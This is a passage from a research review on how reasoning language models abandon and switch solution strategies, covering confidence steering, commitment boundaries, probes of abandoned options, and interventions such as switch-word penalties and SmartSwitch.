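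The confidence direction thus controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which is derived from backtracking itself. But the commitment direction hardly changes the model's stated confidence. The difference is clearest when the directions are used to lower confidence, which fell by 0.3 to 0.6 points with the commitment direction and 3.3 to 5.2 with the confidence direction. One likely reason is that the commitment direction acts mostly on wording, and a model can become less likely to write "But" without becoming more confident in its answer. When Cheng and colleagues translated the directions into the tokens they favor, the commitment direction gave words like "However" and "But", while Olmo's confidence direction gave "questionable" at one end and "flawless" at the other.

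The effect lasts beyond the next word. Cheng and colleagues steered every token the models generated after a proposal in the middle of a trace. Steering toward confidence shortened the rest of the trace by 1,323 tokens on average and removed 4.2 further proposals. Steering away from it added 2,511 tokens and 4.8 proposals, and accuracy changed little in either case. When they steered from the first token, traces were 8% to 20% shorter, but Olmo's accuracy on the 2026 AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. Doubt may be more useful early in a trace, before the model has an answer, than after it has proposed one.

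These results show that confidence can drive backtracking, but they don't establish that it normally does. Cheng and colleagues point out that a model may use the direction less on its own than under steering. Without steering, the strength of the signal at a proposal correlated with stopping there in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen3 (0.64) but not in the distilled model (0.00). Models also sometimes stop without being confident, remarking on how much time they have already spent.

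A bigger limitation for strategy switches is that all the measurements start from a proposed answer. In the first constructed trace of the divisibility problem, the model drops the block count before it has proposed any answer whose confidence could be measured. A model might leave a method because its confidence in the method is low or because the next step would be long and repetitive, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

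### When the answer stops changing

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point in a trace where the model settles on its final answer. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer at once, and recorded its confidence $p_i$, the probability of the most likely first token of the answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

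$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The size of this jump is the evidence that models commit suddenly, since even a trace with gradual commitment would have a largest increase. After the boundary, the model's confidence stayed high and its forced answer almost always matched the final one.

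The boundary comes early in some models. Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning and traces in which reasoning raised its confidence only slightly.

To test whether the later text matters, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 and made the model answer again:

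| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison favors that result. When Scalena and colleagues changed the later numbers, they left the earlier ones intact, so the model could still work from the correct version. When they changed the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary. The later text matters too, since changing half of its numbers altered the answer in 28% of cases. Scalena and colleagues caution that it may also have uses their test can't detect.

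In a good share of traces, the model was temporarily confident in other answers before the boundary. Those traces were more than twice as long as traces that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens versus 306). Separate traces for the same question tended to include the same temporary answers, so which wrong answers a model considers seems to depend more on the question than on chance.

Probes could locate the boundary from the activations. On MATH-500, they detected it within two sentences in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 98% of Qwen3-14B's, but in only 62% of Gemma's.

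*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a more gradual rise in average accuracy, but an average can rise gradually even if every trace jumps from wrong to right. When small Qwen2.5 models had to answer school word problems partway through their reasoning, accuracy was 14% after the second step and 27% after the third, and reached 56% with the complete reasoning. Fewer than 4% of the eventually correct answers were available after the first step. If ten traces each go from wrong to right in one step, each at a different step, their average accuracy rises by 10 points at a time.

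Scalena and colleagues didn't mark changes of method, so nobody knows how many switches come before the boundary and how many come after. The side affects what a switch can do. If a model completes the block count, gets 401 and then counts multiples, it has probably already crossed the boundary, and the second method checks the answer. If it drops the block count unfinished, it probably hasn't crossed the boundary yet, and the second method supplies the answer.

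### Does the model still represent what it abandoned?

After a switch, the model can always retrieve the abandoned attempt from the text, where it remains. When Qwen3-8B returned to abandoned branches in the puzzles that Li and colleagues used, it could have picked them up from its own trace. It is harder to determine whether the model keeps processing an abandoned option in a way that affects its later steps. Existing studies address this question in several ways, but none starts from an abandoned method.

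One line of work asks whether a model represents solutions that it never writes down. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models to find a path through a network from a start to a goal. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. The researchers compressed the model's activations into a single code, $Z_H$, before it wrote anything, and did the same for each path. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

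$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Before the model wrote one correct path, its activations contained more information about the other correct path than about the decoy. The ratio was 7.6 or 6.3 for short paths, depending on how the model was trained, but only 1.5 or 1.8 for longer ones. Small models can therefore carry information about a correct alternative, though less of it on harder problems. This measurement doesn't cover a switch, however, because the model had neither started the other path nor rejected it.

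In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) observed options that a model favored and then dropped. They studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that reasons without writing text. It repeatedly passes its activations through the same four layers, and researchers can read off its leading answer after each pass. They gave it 260 multiple-choice questions, with 30 passes each, and counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer.

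This happened in 32% of cases. In 72% of the reversals, the abandoned option was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first leaned toward "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm". This pattern suggests that the model initially favors an answer based on surface similarity and then replaces it with a better one.

Cui and Ye compare the 72% with 25%, the chance level for four options. Their table divides all the abandoned options among the three wrong answers, so a third seems a fairer comparison, though 72% is still far above that. The new answer was correct in only 52% of reversals, so nearly half of them replaced one wrong answer with another. The definition of a reversal requires only that an option lead, however narrowly, so some reversals may be small shifts between options that the model rated almost equally.

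Huginn is a useful contrast to models with a written trace because its abandoned answer, "fish", never enters the text, so the model can't reread it. But the study follows a choice among four given answers, not among methods, and does not test whether the dropped answer affects later passes.

Testing whether a model considered an option it rejected is difficult even in a simple task. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) separates three claims: that a model's activations contain information about an option, that the model actively works the option out, and that this influences its choice. Sion tested only the first. Gemma 4 31B read a list of rules that linked invented states and chose between two opening moves. A probe had to identify the second state along the path the model did not choose, using the activations from just before the choice.

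The probe was right on both problems in only 2.0% of 293 matched pairs, while a simple program that used features of the text and the model's choice was right on both in 19.5%. This is weak evidence about Gemma, because Sion then found that the probe couldn't reliably identify even states named in the prompt. An improved probe reached 69%, but only two states were possible at that depth, and a program that identified the one on the chosen path and got the other by elimination scored 82%.

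In a final version, Sion swapped the roles of two states on the unchosen path but kept the model's choice and the list of candidates the same, so elimination could not help. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18). The probe passed its control tests, so it was not broken, but Sion draws no conclusion about whether Gemma represents the unchosen path.

There are signs that useful information can remain in a model after its reasoning goes wrong. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), Mehrafarin and colleagues copied activations from a reasoning trace into a separate run of the model and could recover the correct answer even from traces that ended in a wrong one. We would expect this if a model sometimes abandons a correct result without losing it internally, but it could also happen in a trace that uses only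 one method.

In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each step in a trace depends on each earlier step. They multiplied the model's attention to an earlier token by how sensitive its prediction was to a small change in that attention, then averaged the results over whole steps. In wrong traces, the early layers drew mostly on the current step and its neighbors, and in the deeper layers the influence of earlier reasoning faded faster than in correct traces.

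Earlier steps have less influence in traces that fail, but this can be true alongside the finding that failed branches harm later reasoning. Xu and colleagues don't separate abandoned steps from those still in use, so a model could make less use of the question and its sound results while still drawing on a failed attempt it had just written.

### Following one method through a switch

A few searches of the preprint literature turned up no study that follows a named method through a switch in a large reasoning model's activations, though one may exist. The closest is *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, in which Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find inputs that would make a short program produce a given output. The model could derive the inputs step by step or try one combination after another.

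Pang and Wang trained one version of a model only on programs where several inputs give the same output. It used derivation in 85% of familiar problems but in fewer than half on three harder sets. On these harder problems, a probe could predict the strategy from the activations at the start of the trace, before the model had analyzed the program. A second version, whose training also included programs with exactly one correct input, used derivation far more often on the harder problems, and the probe could predict its strategy only after the model had analyzed the program. The first version may therefore start with a habitual strategy, while the second may choose one to suit the problem.

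Each trace has only one label, and Pang and Wang count everything except pure trial and error as derivation. If a trace started with derivation and then fell back on trying combinations, it would be labeled derivation, and the label would not show the switch.

A study of switches would need to label the method used in each passage. For the divisibility problem, researchers could train probes on traces that each use only one method, so that the probes learn to recognize counting in blocks, counting multiples and listing numbers. They could then apply the probes to traces that switch from blocks to multiples. The third method matters because, with only two, a probe that recognizes the current method also identifies the abandoned one by elimination, which is the problem Sion ran into.

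Researchers would measure how long before the switch the signal for blocks starts to weaken. They could also stop the trace at several points, sample 100 continuations from each, and count how many soon change method. If the signal weakens while the share of continuations that switch rises, the change begins before it appears in the text. If both stay flat until "Alternatively", the switch may depend largely on which word was randomly sampled.

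After the switch, the study would need two comparisons. One is with fresh traces that count multiples from the start. The other is with traces where the question itself includes the block count, described as someone else's work, because any mention of blocks in the text could set off the probe. Here are invented scores from the probe for blocks, where 1 means certain:

| Tokens into the second method | Switched traces | Fresh traces | Someone else's block count in the question |
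|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

In this example, the model at first represents its own abandoned method more strongly than a block count it has only read. By 500 tokens the difference has disappeared, and the remaining signal is no stronger than the text alone would produce. The researchers should exclude positions where the model is about to mention blocks again, since Han and colleagues' results show that a probe can easily pick up the next words instead.

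Finally, the study would have to test whether the model uses what the probe reads. If $\hat v$ is the direction for blocks, scaled to length 1, researchers can remove it from the activations after the switch:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

They could then check whether the model still reuses the 66 from the block count. In the earlier invented example, the model recalculated the 66 in 40 of 100 switched traces, compared with 95 of 100 fresh ones. If removing the direction raised the switched count from 40 to 80, and removing an unrelated direction left it at 40, the model was probably relying on its representation of the abandoned method. If the count stayed at 40 in both cases, the model may have copied the 66 from the text without needing that representation, or the direction may have captured only part of the representation.

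## When should a model switch, and can its switching be changed?

If a model has just failed with one method, whether it should switch depends on how well its other methods would do. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, derive an exact condition for a simple case. A model has several approaches to a problem. It chooses approach $i$ with probability $c_i$, and an attempt with that approach succeeds with probability $s_i$. If the first attempt fails, the model gets one more. With probability $r$ it switches to one of the other approaches, picked at random, and otherwise it keeps the same one. Compared with always keeping the same approach, its chance of solving the problem changes by

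$$\text{gain} = r \sum_i c_i\,(1-s_i)\,(o_i - s_i)$$

where $o_i$ is the average success rate of the approaches other than $i$. Switching pays if the sum is positive.

Suppose a model starts the divisibility problem by counting blocks 70% of the time and by counting multiples the other 30%. The table compares two invented sets of success rates.

| | Blocks succeed 20%, multiples 60% | Blocks succeed 60%, multiples 20% |
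|---|---|---|
| Term for blocks | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.224 | 0.7 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.112 |
| Term for multiples | 0.3 × 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.048 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.096 |
| Sum | +0.176 | −0.016 |
| Solved in two attempts, always staying | 50.4% | 69.6% |
| Solved in two attempts, always switching | 68.0% | 68.0% |

In the first case, a model that fails has usually chosen the worse method. In the second case, it usually starts with the better method, and 54% of its failures are bad luck with that method, so switching does slightly more harm than good. With these success rates, switching after a failure helps only if the model starts with the better method less than two-thirds of the time.

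The condition applies to a model that is equally likely to leave any method. A model that switched only after failing with the worse method would solve 72.8% of problems in the first case and 79.2% in the second, more than if it always stayed or always switched. Accuracy can therefore depend more on which methods a model leaves than on how often it switches.

The derivation assumes that the model can detect a failed attempt and that a second try with the same method is as likely to succeed as the first. The second assumption is doubtful because models often repeat themselves. In Verma's programming experiments, a third to two-thirds of new attempts nearly copied the failed program when it was in the prompt. If a second try at blocks succeeded 50% of the time instead of 60%, the sum in the second case would be +0.012, and switching would become the better choice. The condition also covers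 only finished attempts, but a model often leaves a method halfway, as in the first constructed trace.

Choraria and colleagues didn't test the condition, because "wait" can precede either a new approach or a continuation of the old one, and telling them apart would require an LLM judge. They did test a related choice by comparing 16 fresh solutions with using most of that budget to rework a few promising beginnings. On 1,024 hard mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen3 4B solved 90.0% at least once with fresh solutions, but only 63.8% with reworking, which branched at uncertain tokens. For a version trained by reinforcement learning, reworking raised the share from 68.9% to 74.7%.

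The researchers attribute the difference to base models' more varied approaches, which make fresh samples more valuable. But the base version of OLMo 3 7B also gained from reworking (85.1% to 90.7%), so variety can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, the same rule can help one model and hurt another.

### Finding the first wrong step

Whether a model benefits from a failed attempt also depends on where it locates the mistake. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, treat a solution as a sequence of steps with several options at each. After a failed attempt, the model identifies a step as wrong and becomes less likely to take it again. They prove that if the model identifies the first wrong step often enough, the number of attempts it needs grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, whereas with independent samples it can grow exponentially.

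Suppose a simplified problem has 20 steps, and at each step the model is equally likely to choose the right option or the wrong one. Sampling a fresh solution each time succeeds about once in a million tries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). If the model instead returns to its first wrong step after each failure and takes the other option, it fails 10 times on average, and at most 20 times, before it succeeds.

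If the model detects mistakes only in the second half of each attempt, most of this advantage disappears. Wolf and colleagues show that its chance of getting the first step right then stays the same for exponentially many attempts, about a thousand in this example. The second constructed trace has this problem because the model drops the words "not by 15" at the start. Fixing the last ten numbers or changing the method can't help until it rereads the question.

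Their proof also assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has identified as wrong, but real models often do, as Qwen3-8B did in the puzzles that Li and colleagues studied. The proof further assumes that rejecting a step changes the probabilities only at that point, so it leaves out the broader influence of a failed attempt on later ones.

Wolf and colleagues also measured how often real reasoning models reach the correct answer when they continue from different points in their traces on the 2025 AIME. This success rate generally rose over the course of traces that ended correctly, but stayed low and fluctuated in the others. Passages of self-correction sometimes lowered it and sometimes raised it sharply, so reconsidering is not reliably good or bad.

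### Penalizing switch words

The simplest way to make a model stay with a method is to make switch words less likely. Wang and colleagues proposed this in January 2025, in the paper that introduced underthinking. Their method lowers the score of each switch word for a while after a new thought begins:

$$\hat z_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v} - \alpha & \text{if } v \text{ is a switch word and } t < t_0 + \beta \\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

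Here $t_0$ is the position where the current thought began, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty, and $\beta$ is how many tokens it lasts. The chosen values, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, came from trying different settings on the 2022 and 2023 AIME.

A penalty of 3 is large enough to lower the probability of "Alternatively" at temperature 1 from about 12% to 0.7% in the example from the start of this report. Once the thought is 600 tokens old, the probability returns to normal.

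The method needs no training. The table shows accuracy over 32 responses per question, and the average number of switch words in a response.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, before → after | Switch words, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH-500 problems | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, 2024 AIME | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
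| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 2024 AIME | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2024 AIME | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every row, but not in proportion to the drop in switch words. The largest gain, 5.8 points, came where switch words fell by only 14%. In the other rows, switch words fell by 45% to 65% and accuracy rose by 0.6 to 2.7 points. If premature switching were the main cause of errors, larger drops in switch words should have raised accuracy more. DeepSeek-R1's gain of one point could easily be chance.

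Prompting a model to persist didn't work. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, it used slightly fewer switch words (12.0 instead of 13.8), but its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%.

Li and colleagues object that such a penalty suppresses justified switches as often as premature ones, since half of the steps with a switch word in their puzzles left a branch that was already dead. By their own labels, it seems to suppress justified switches more often than premature ones. Only about 3% of the steps with a switch word abandoned a viable branch, so about 15 steps left a dead branch for each one that left a viable branch. That ratio is probably too high, because the switch word sometimes comes a step before the model abandons the branch.

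The objection gives good reason to expect the penalty to make models write unnecessary text, but it doesn't show that the penalty lowers accuracy. A model with good reason to abandon a method can still do so after 600 tokens, or earlier without using a switch word. The penalty may therefore also miss the many premature switches that happen without a switch word.

### Sending the model back to a promising idea

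SmartSwitch, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to keep justified switches and undo the others. It works as follows:

1. A program watches the trace for phrases such as "Alternatively".
2. When one appears, a process reward model scores the thought that the model is leaving.
3. If the score is above 0.70, the program deletes the start of the new thought and returns to the end of the old one.
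4. It inserts a prompt that begins "Wait, this seems like a promising idea" and lets the model continue.

The program interrupts at most three times per problem. If the score is too low, the switch stands.

SmartSwitch's reported gains are much larger than those from the switch-word penalty. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 28.9% with neither method, 31.3% with the penalty and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. On the 2025 AIME, SmartSwitch raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 30.0% to 53.3%, and that of QwQ-32B from 63.3% to 73.3%. Gains on MATH-500 were at most 2 points.

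A test of different score thresholds makes these gains hard to believe. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME for the four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and for QwQ-32B.

| Model | No intervention | Threshold 0.69 | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 30.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 43.3% |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
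| 32 billion | 72.6% | 63.3% | 76.7% | 63.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 73.3% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

Moving the threshold up or down by 0.01 removes nearly all the gain for two models and makes the other three perform worse than with no intervention. Such a small change should affect only thoughts with scores very close to 0.70, so a sharp peak at the same value for five models is implausible. More likely, 0.70 did best partly by chance on the same questions that Zhang and colleagues then used to report the result. They conclude instead that choosing the optimal threshold is crucial.

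The scores also appear to come from single runs. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged 32 responses per question, but every SmartSwitch score in their main results for the two AIME exams equals a whole number of questions out of 30 (40.0% is 12 of 30). Averages over 32 responses would almost never all do so. In a single run of 30 questions, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 9 points, so even the 11-point gain for the smallest model could be due to chance.

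SmartSwitch's benefit also depends on the reward model. On the 2025 AIME, the smallest model scored 20.0% without SmartSwitch and 36.7% with the chosen reward model, but only 21.1% to 24.8% with three others. Encouraging a model to continue a thought is also risky when the thought's score is wrong. Wolf and colleagues prove that, in their setting, making a wrong step more likely always lowers the chance of a correct solution. This may be why the small model's accuracy fell slightly when it was told to persist at every switch, without the thought being scored first.

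### Acting before the model leaves a branch

Li and colleagues suggest another way to spare justified switches. The switch-word penalty would apply only until the model has checked its current result or ruled it out. In the 24 Game with 1, 7, 8 and 12, for example, the penalty would last while the model was still looking for a way to make 2.

To test whether abandonments can be predicted, the researchers trained a classifier on the state of the solution over the preceding steps. For comparison, they matched each abandonment with up to five similar steps where the model could have abandoned a viable branch but didn't. The classifier scores each step, and its AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a random abandonment scores higher than a random comparison step.

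Suppose two abandonments score 0.9 and 0.4, and three comparison steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The abandonment has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an abandonment and a comparison step, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

On the 24 Game, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91 on problems it had not seen in training. It reached 0.81 when given only the types of the preceding steps, such as "derive" or "verify", and their position in the trace. Li and colleagues give no estimate for abandonment on ZebraLogic or PlanBench. The AUROC for the other failures they could model on those puzzles was between 0.62 and 0.76.

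A high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when abandonments are rare. The best single rule for the 24 Game caught 64% of abandonments, and 47% of the steps it flagged were abandonments. There were five comparison steps per abandonment, so it also flagged about 14% of the comparison steps. If a real trace had 50 such steps per abandonment (an invented figure), only about 8% of the flags would be correct. The rule also depends partly on whether the step itself is a derivation, but an intervention would have to act before the model writes that step.

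Li and colleagues describe the gated penalty as an untested proposal. Someone would first have to train a faster predictor that runs while the model writes. Even if the penalty worked, it would be more likely to shorten traces than to raise accuracy, because on the 24 Game, traces with an abandonment were wrong less often than others of the same length.

It may be better to stop the model once it has checked a complete solution, since many failing 24 Game traces already contained a correct one. The classifier predicted new attempts after a correct solution with an AUROC of 0.87, and did equally well with only step types and position. A monitor would therefore not need to track the full puzzle state, but it would still need a way to tell whether the solution was right.

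### Asking the model to reconsider

These methods all try to prevent switches. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instead prompted the model to reconsider. They let it answer normally, then ran it again with the same settings and added the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." They also tried three other wordings of the cue.

As in their analysis of spontaneous shifts, they used entropy to select the most uncertain fifth of cases, this time from the first pass. They report that prompting the model to reconsider in these cases raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.41 points, with smaller gains on crosswords and Rush Hour.

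This need not conflict with their other finding, that traces with a spontaneous shift are usually right less often, because a model may be more likely to shift when it has started badly. Here the cue comes from outside, so whether the model reconsiders doesn't depend on how it started, and the first and second passes are compared on the same questions. That makes this better evidence about the effect of reconsidering than a comparison of traces with and without a spontaneous shift.

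It is weaker evidence about switching strategy. The cue doesn't require a different method, so the model could respond by checking its arithmetic or repeating the same method. A second pass also gives the model more tokens, which may matter a good deal because the mathematics prompt limited each response to 750. A second pass without the cue would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempt alone. The 8.41-point gain is also a net figure, since a model that reconsiders can replace right answers as well as wrong ones.

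Prompting doubt and suppressing it could both be useful at different times, as the steering experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest.

### Choosing among finished traces

Another option is to sample several traces without changing how the model switches, then keep the one that looks best. Feng and colleagues selected traces by their Failed-Step Fraction and saw gains of up to 10% on the 2025 AIME.

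This costs a lot of compute. Besides writing 64 solutions per question, someone has to have another model redraw each one as a graph, which comes to 1,920 graphs for a 30-question exam. Taking the most common answer or the shortest response needs no second model. Wang and colleagues tried both on the 2024 AIME with 16 responses per question:

| Model | Average response | Most common answer | Shortest response | Most common answer, with penalty |
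|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% | 44.6% | 45.1% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.3% | 68.9% | 77.5% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% | 79.7% | 83.2% | 82.1% |

For DeepSeek-R1, choosing the shortest response gained 9.4 points, while the switch-word penalty alone gained 1.0. Selection requires 16 times as many responses, so the two methods don't use equal compute. But the gain from selection shows that these models often produce a good trace without any change to their switching. Feng and colleagues found that selecting traces by Failed-Step Fraction worked better than selecting by length, though they used a different exam and different models.

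Selecting answers by voting also raised QwQ-32B-Preview's score more with the penalty (9.9 points) than without it (6.3 points), perhaps because the penalty made the correct answer more common among the samples.

### Training on alternative strategies

Developers could also train a model to make better use of the strategies it already has, rather than intervene while it writes. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, September 2026) presents one such method. It starts from a weakness of GRPO, which compares several sampled solutions to the same problem and rewards the better ones. If all the solutions are wrong, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

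One study grouped a model's solutions by its internal activations and found seven candidate strategies. For five of them, describing the strategy in the prompt reliably changed how the model solved a problem. Without such a prompt, the model usually concentrated on one strategy per problem. When all of its first solutions failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than drawing the same number of extra samples with the usual strategy. If the study identified the best alternative only after seeing the results, this comparison is biased toward switching, because a model would have to choose without that knowledge.

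During training, the model tries every problem with six prompts, one for each strategy and one with no strategy. It writes two solutions for each, and the method then distributes an average of ten more per problem among the prompts most likely to produce both right and wrong answers. Suppose the method estimates a prompt's success rate at $m$ before any attempt, and both solutions then fail. The estimate counts as much as four observations, so the chance that the next solution succeeds becomes

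$$\frac{4m}{4+2} = \frac{2m}{3}$$

If $m$ was 50%, this chance is 33%, and another attempt is worthwhile. If $m$ was 10%, it is under 7%, and the method will usually use its samples elsewhere.

The model then learns from the successful solutions as if it had written them without a strategy in the prompt. A correction gives less weight to solutions the model would rarely have written without that strategy prompt. A smaller training term keeps the strategy prompts effective, because during ordinary training some of them stopped working before the model had adopted their strategies on its own.

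The new method produced modest but fairly consistent improvements. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks was 33.9% before training, 34.6% after GRPO and 36.9% after the new method. For the 3-billion-parameter version, the figures were 26.4%, 27.2% and 28.1%. After training with the new method, the model also solved 26% of the problems it had initially failed, compared with 17% after GRPO.

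Each prompt in this method assigns one strategy or none, and the switching happens between separate solutions. So the results don't show that the trained model gets better at changing strategy partway through a trace. It may instead get better at choosing which strategy to start with. If so, it would have less to gain from switching after a failure, according to the condition that Choraria and colleagues derived.
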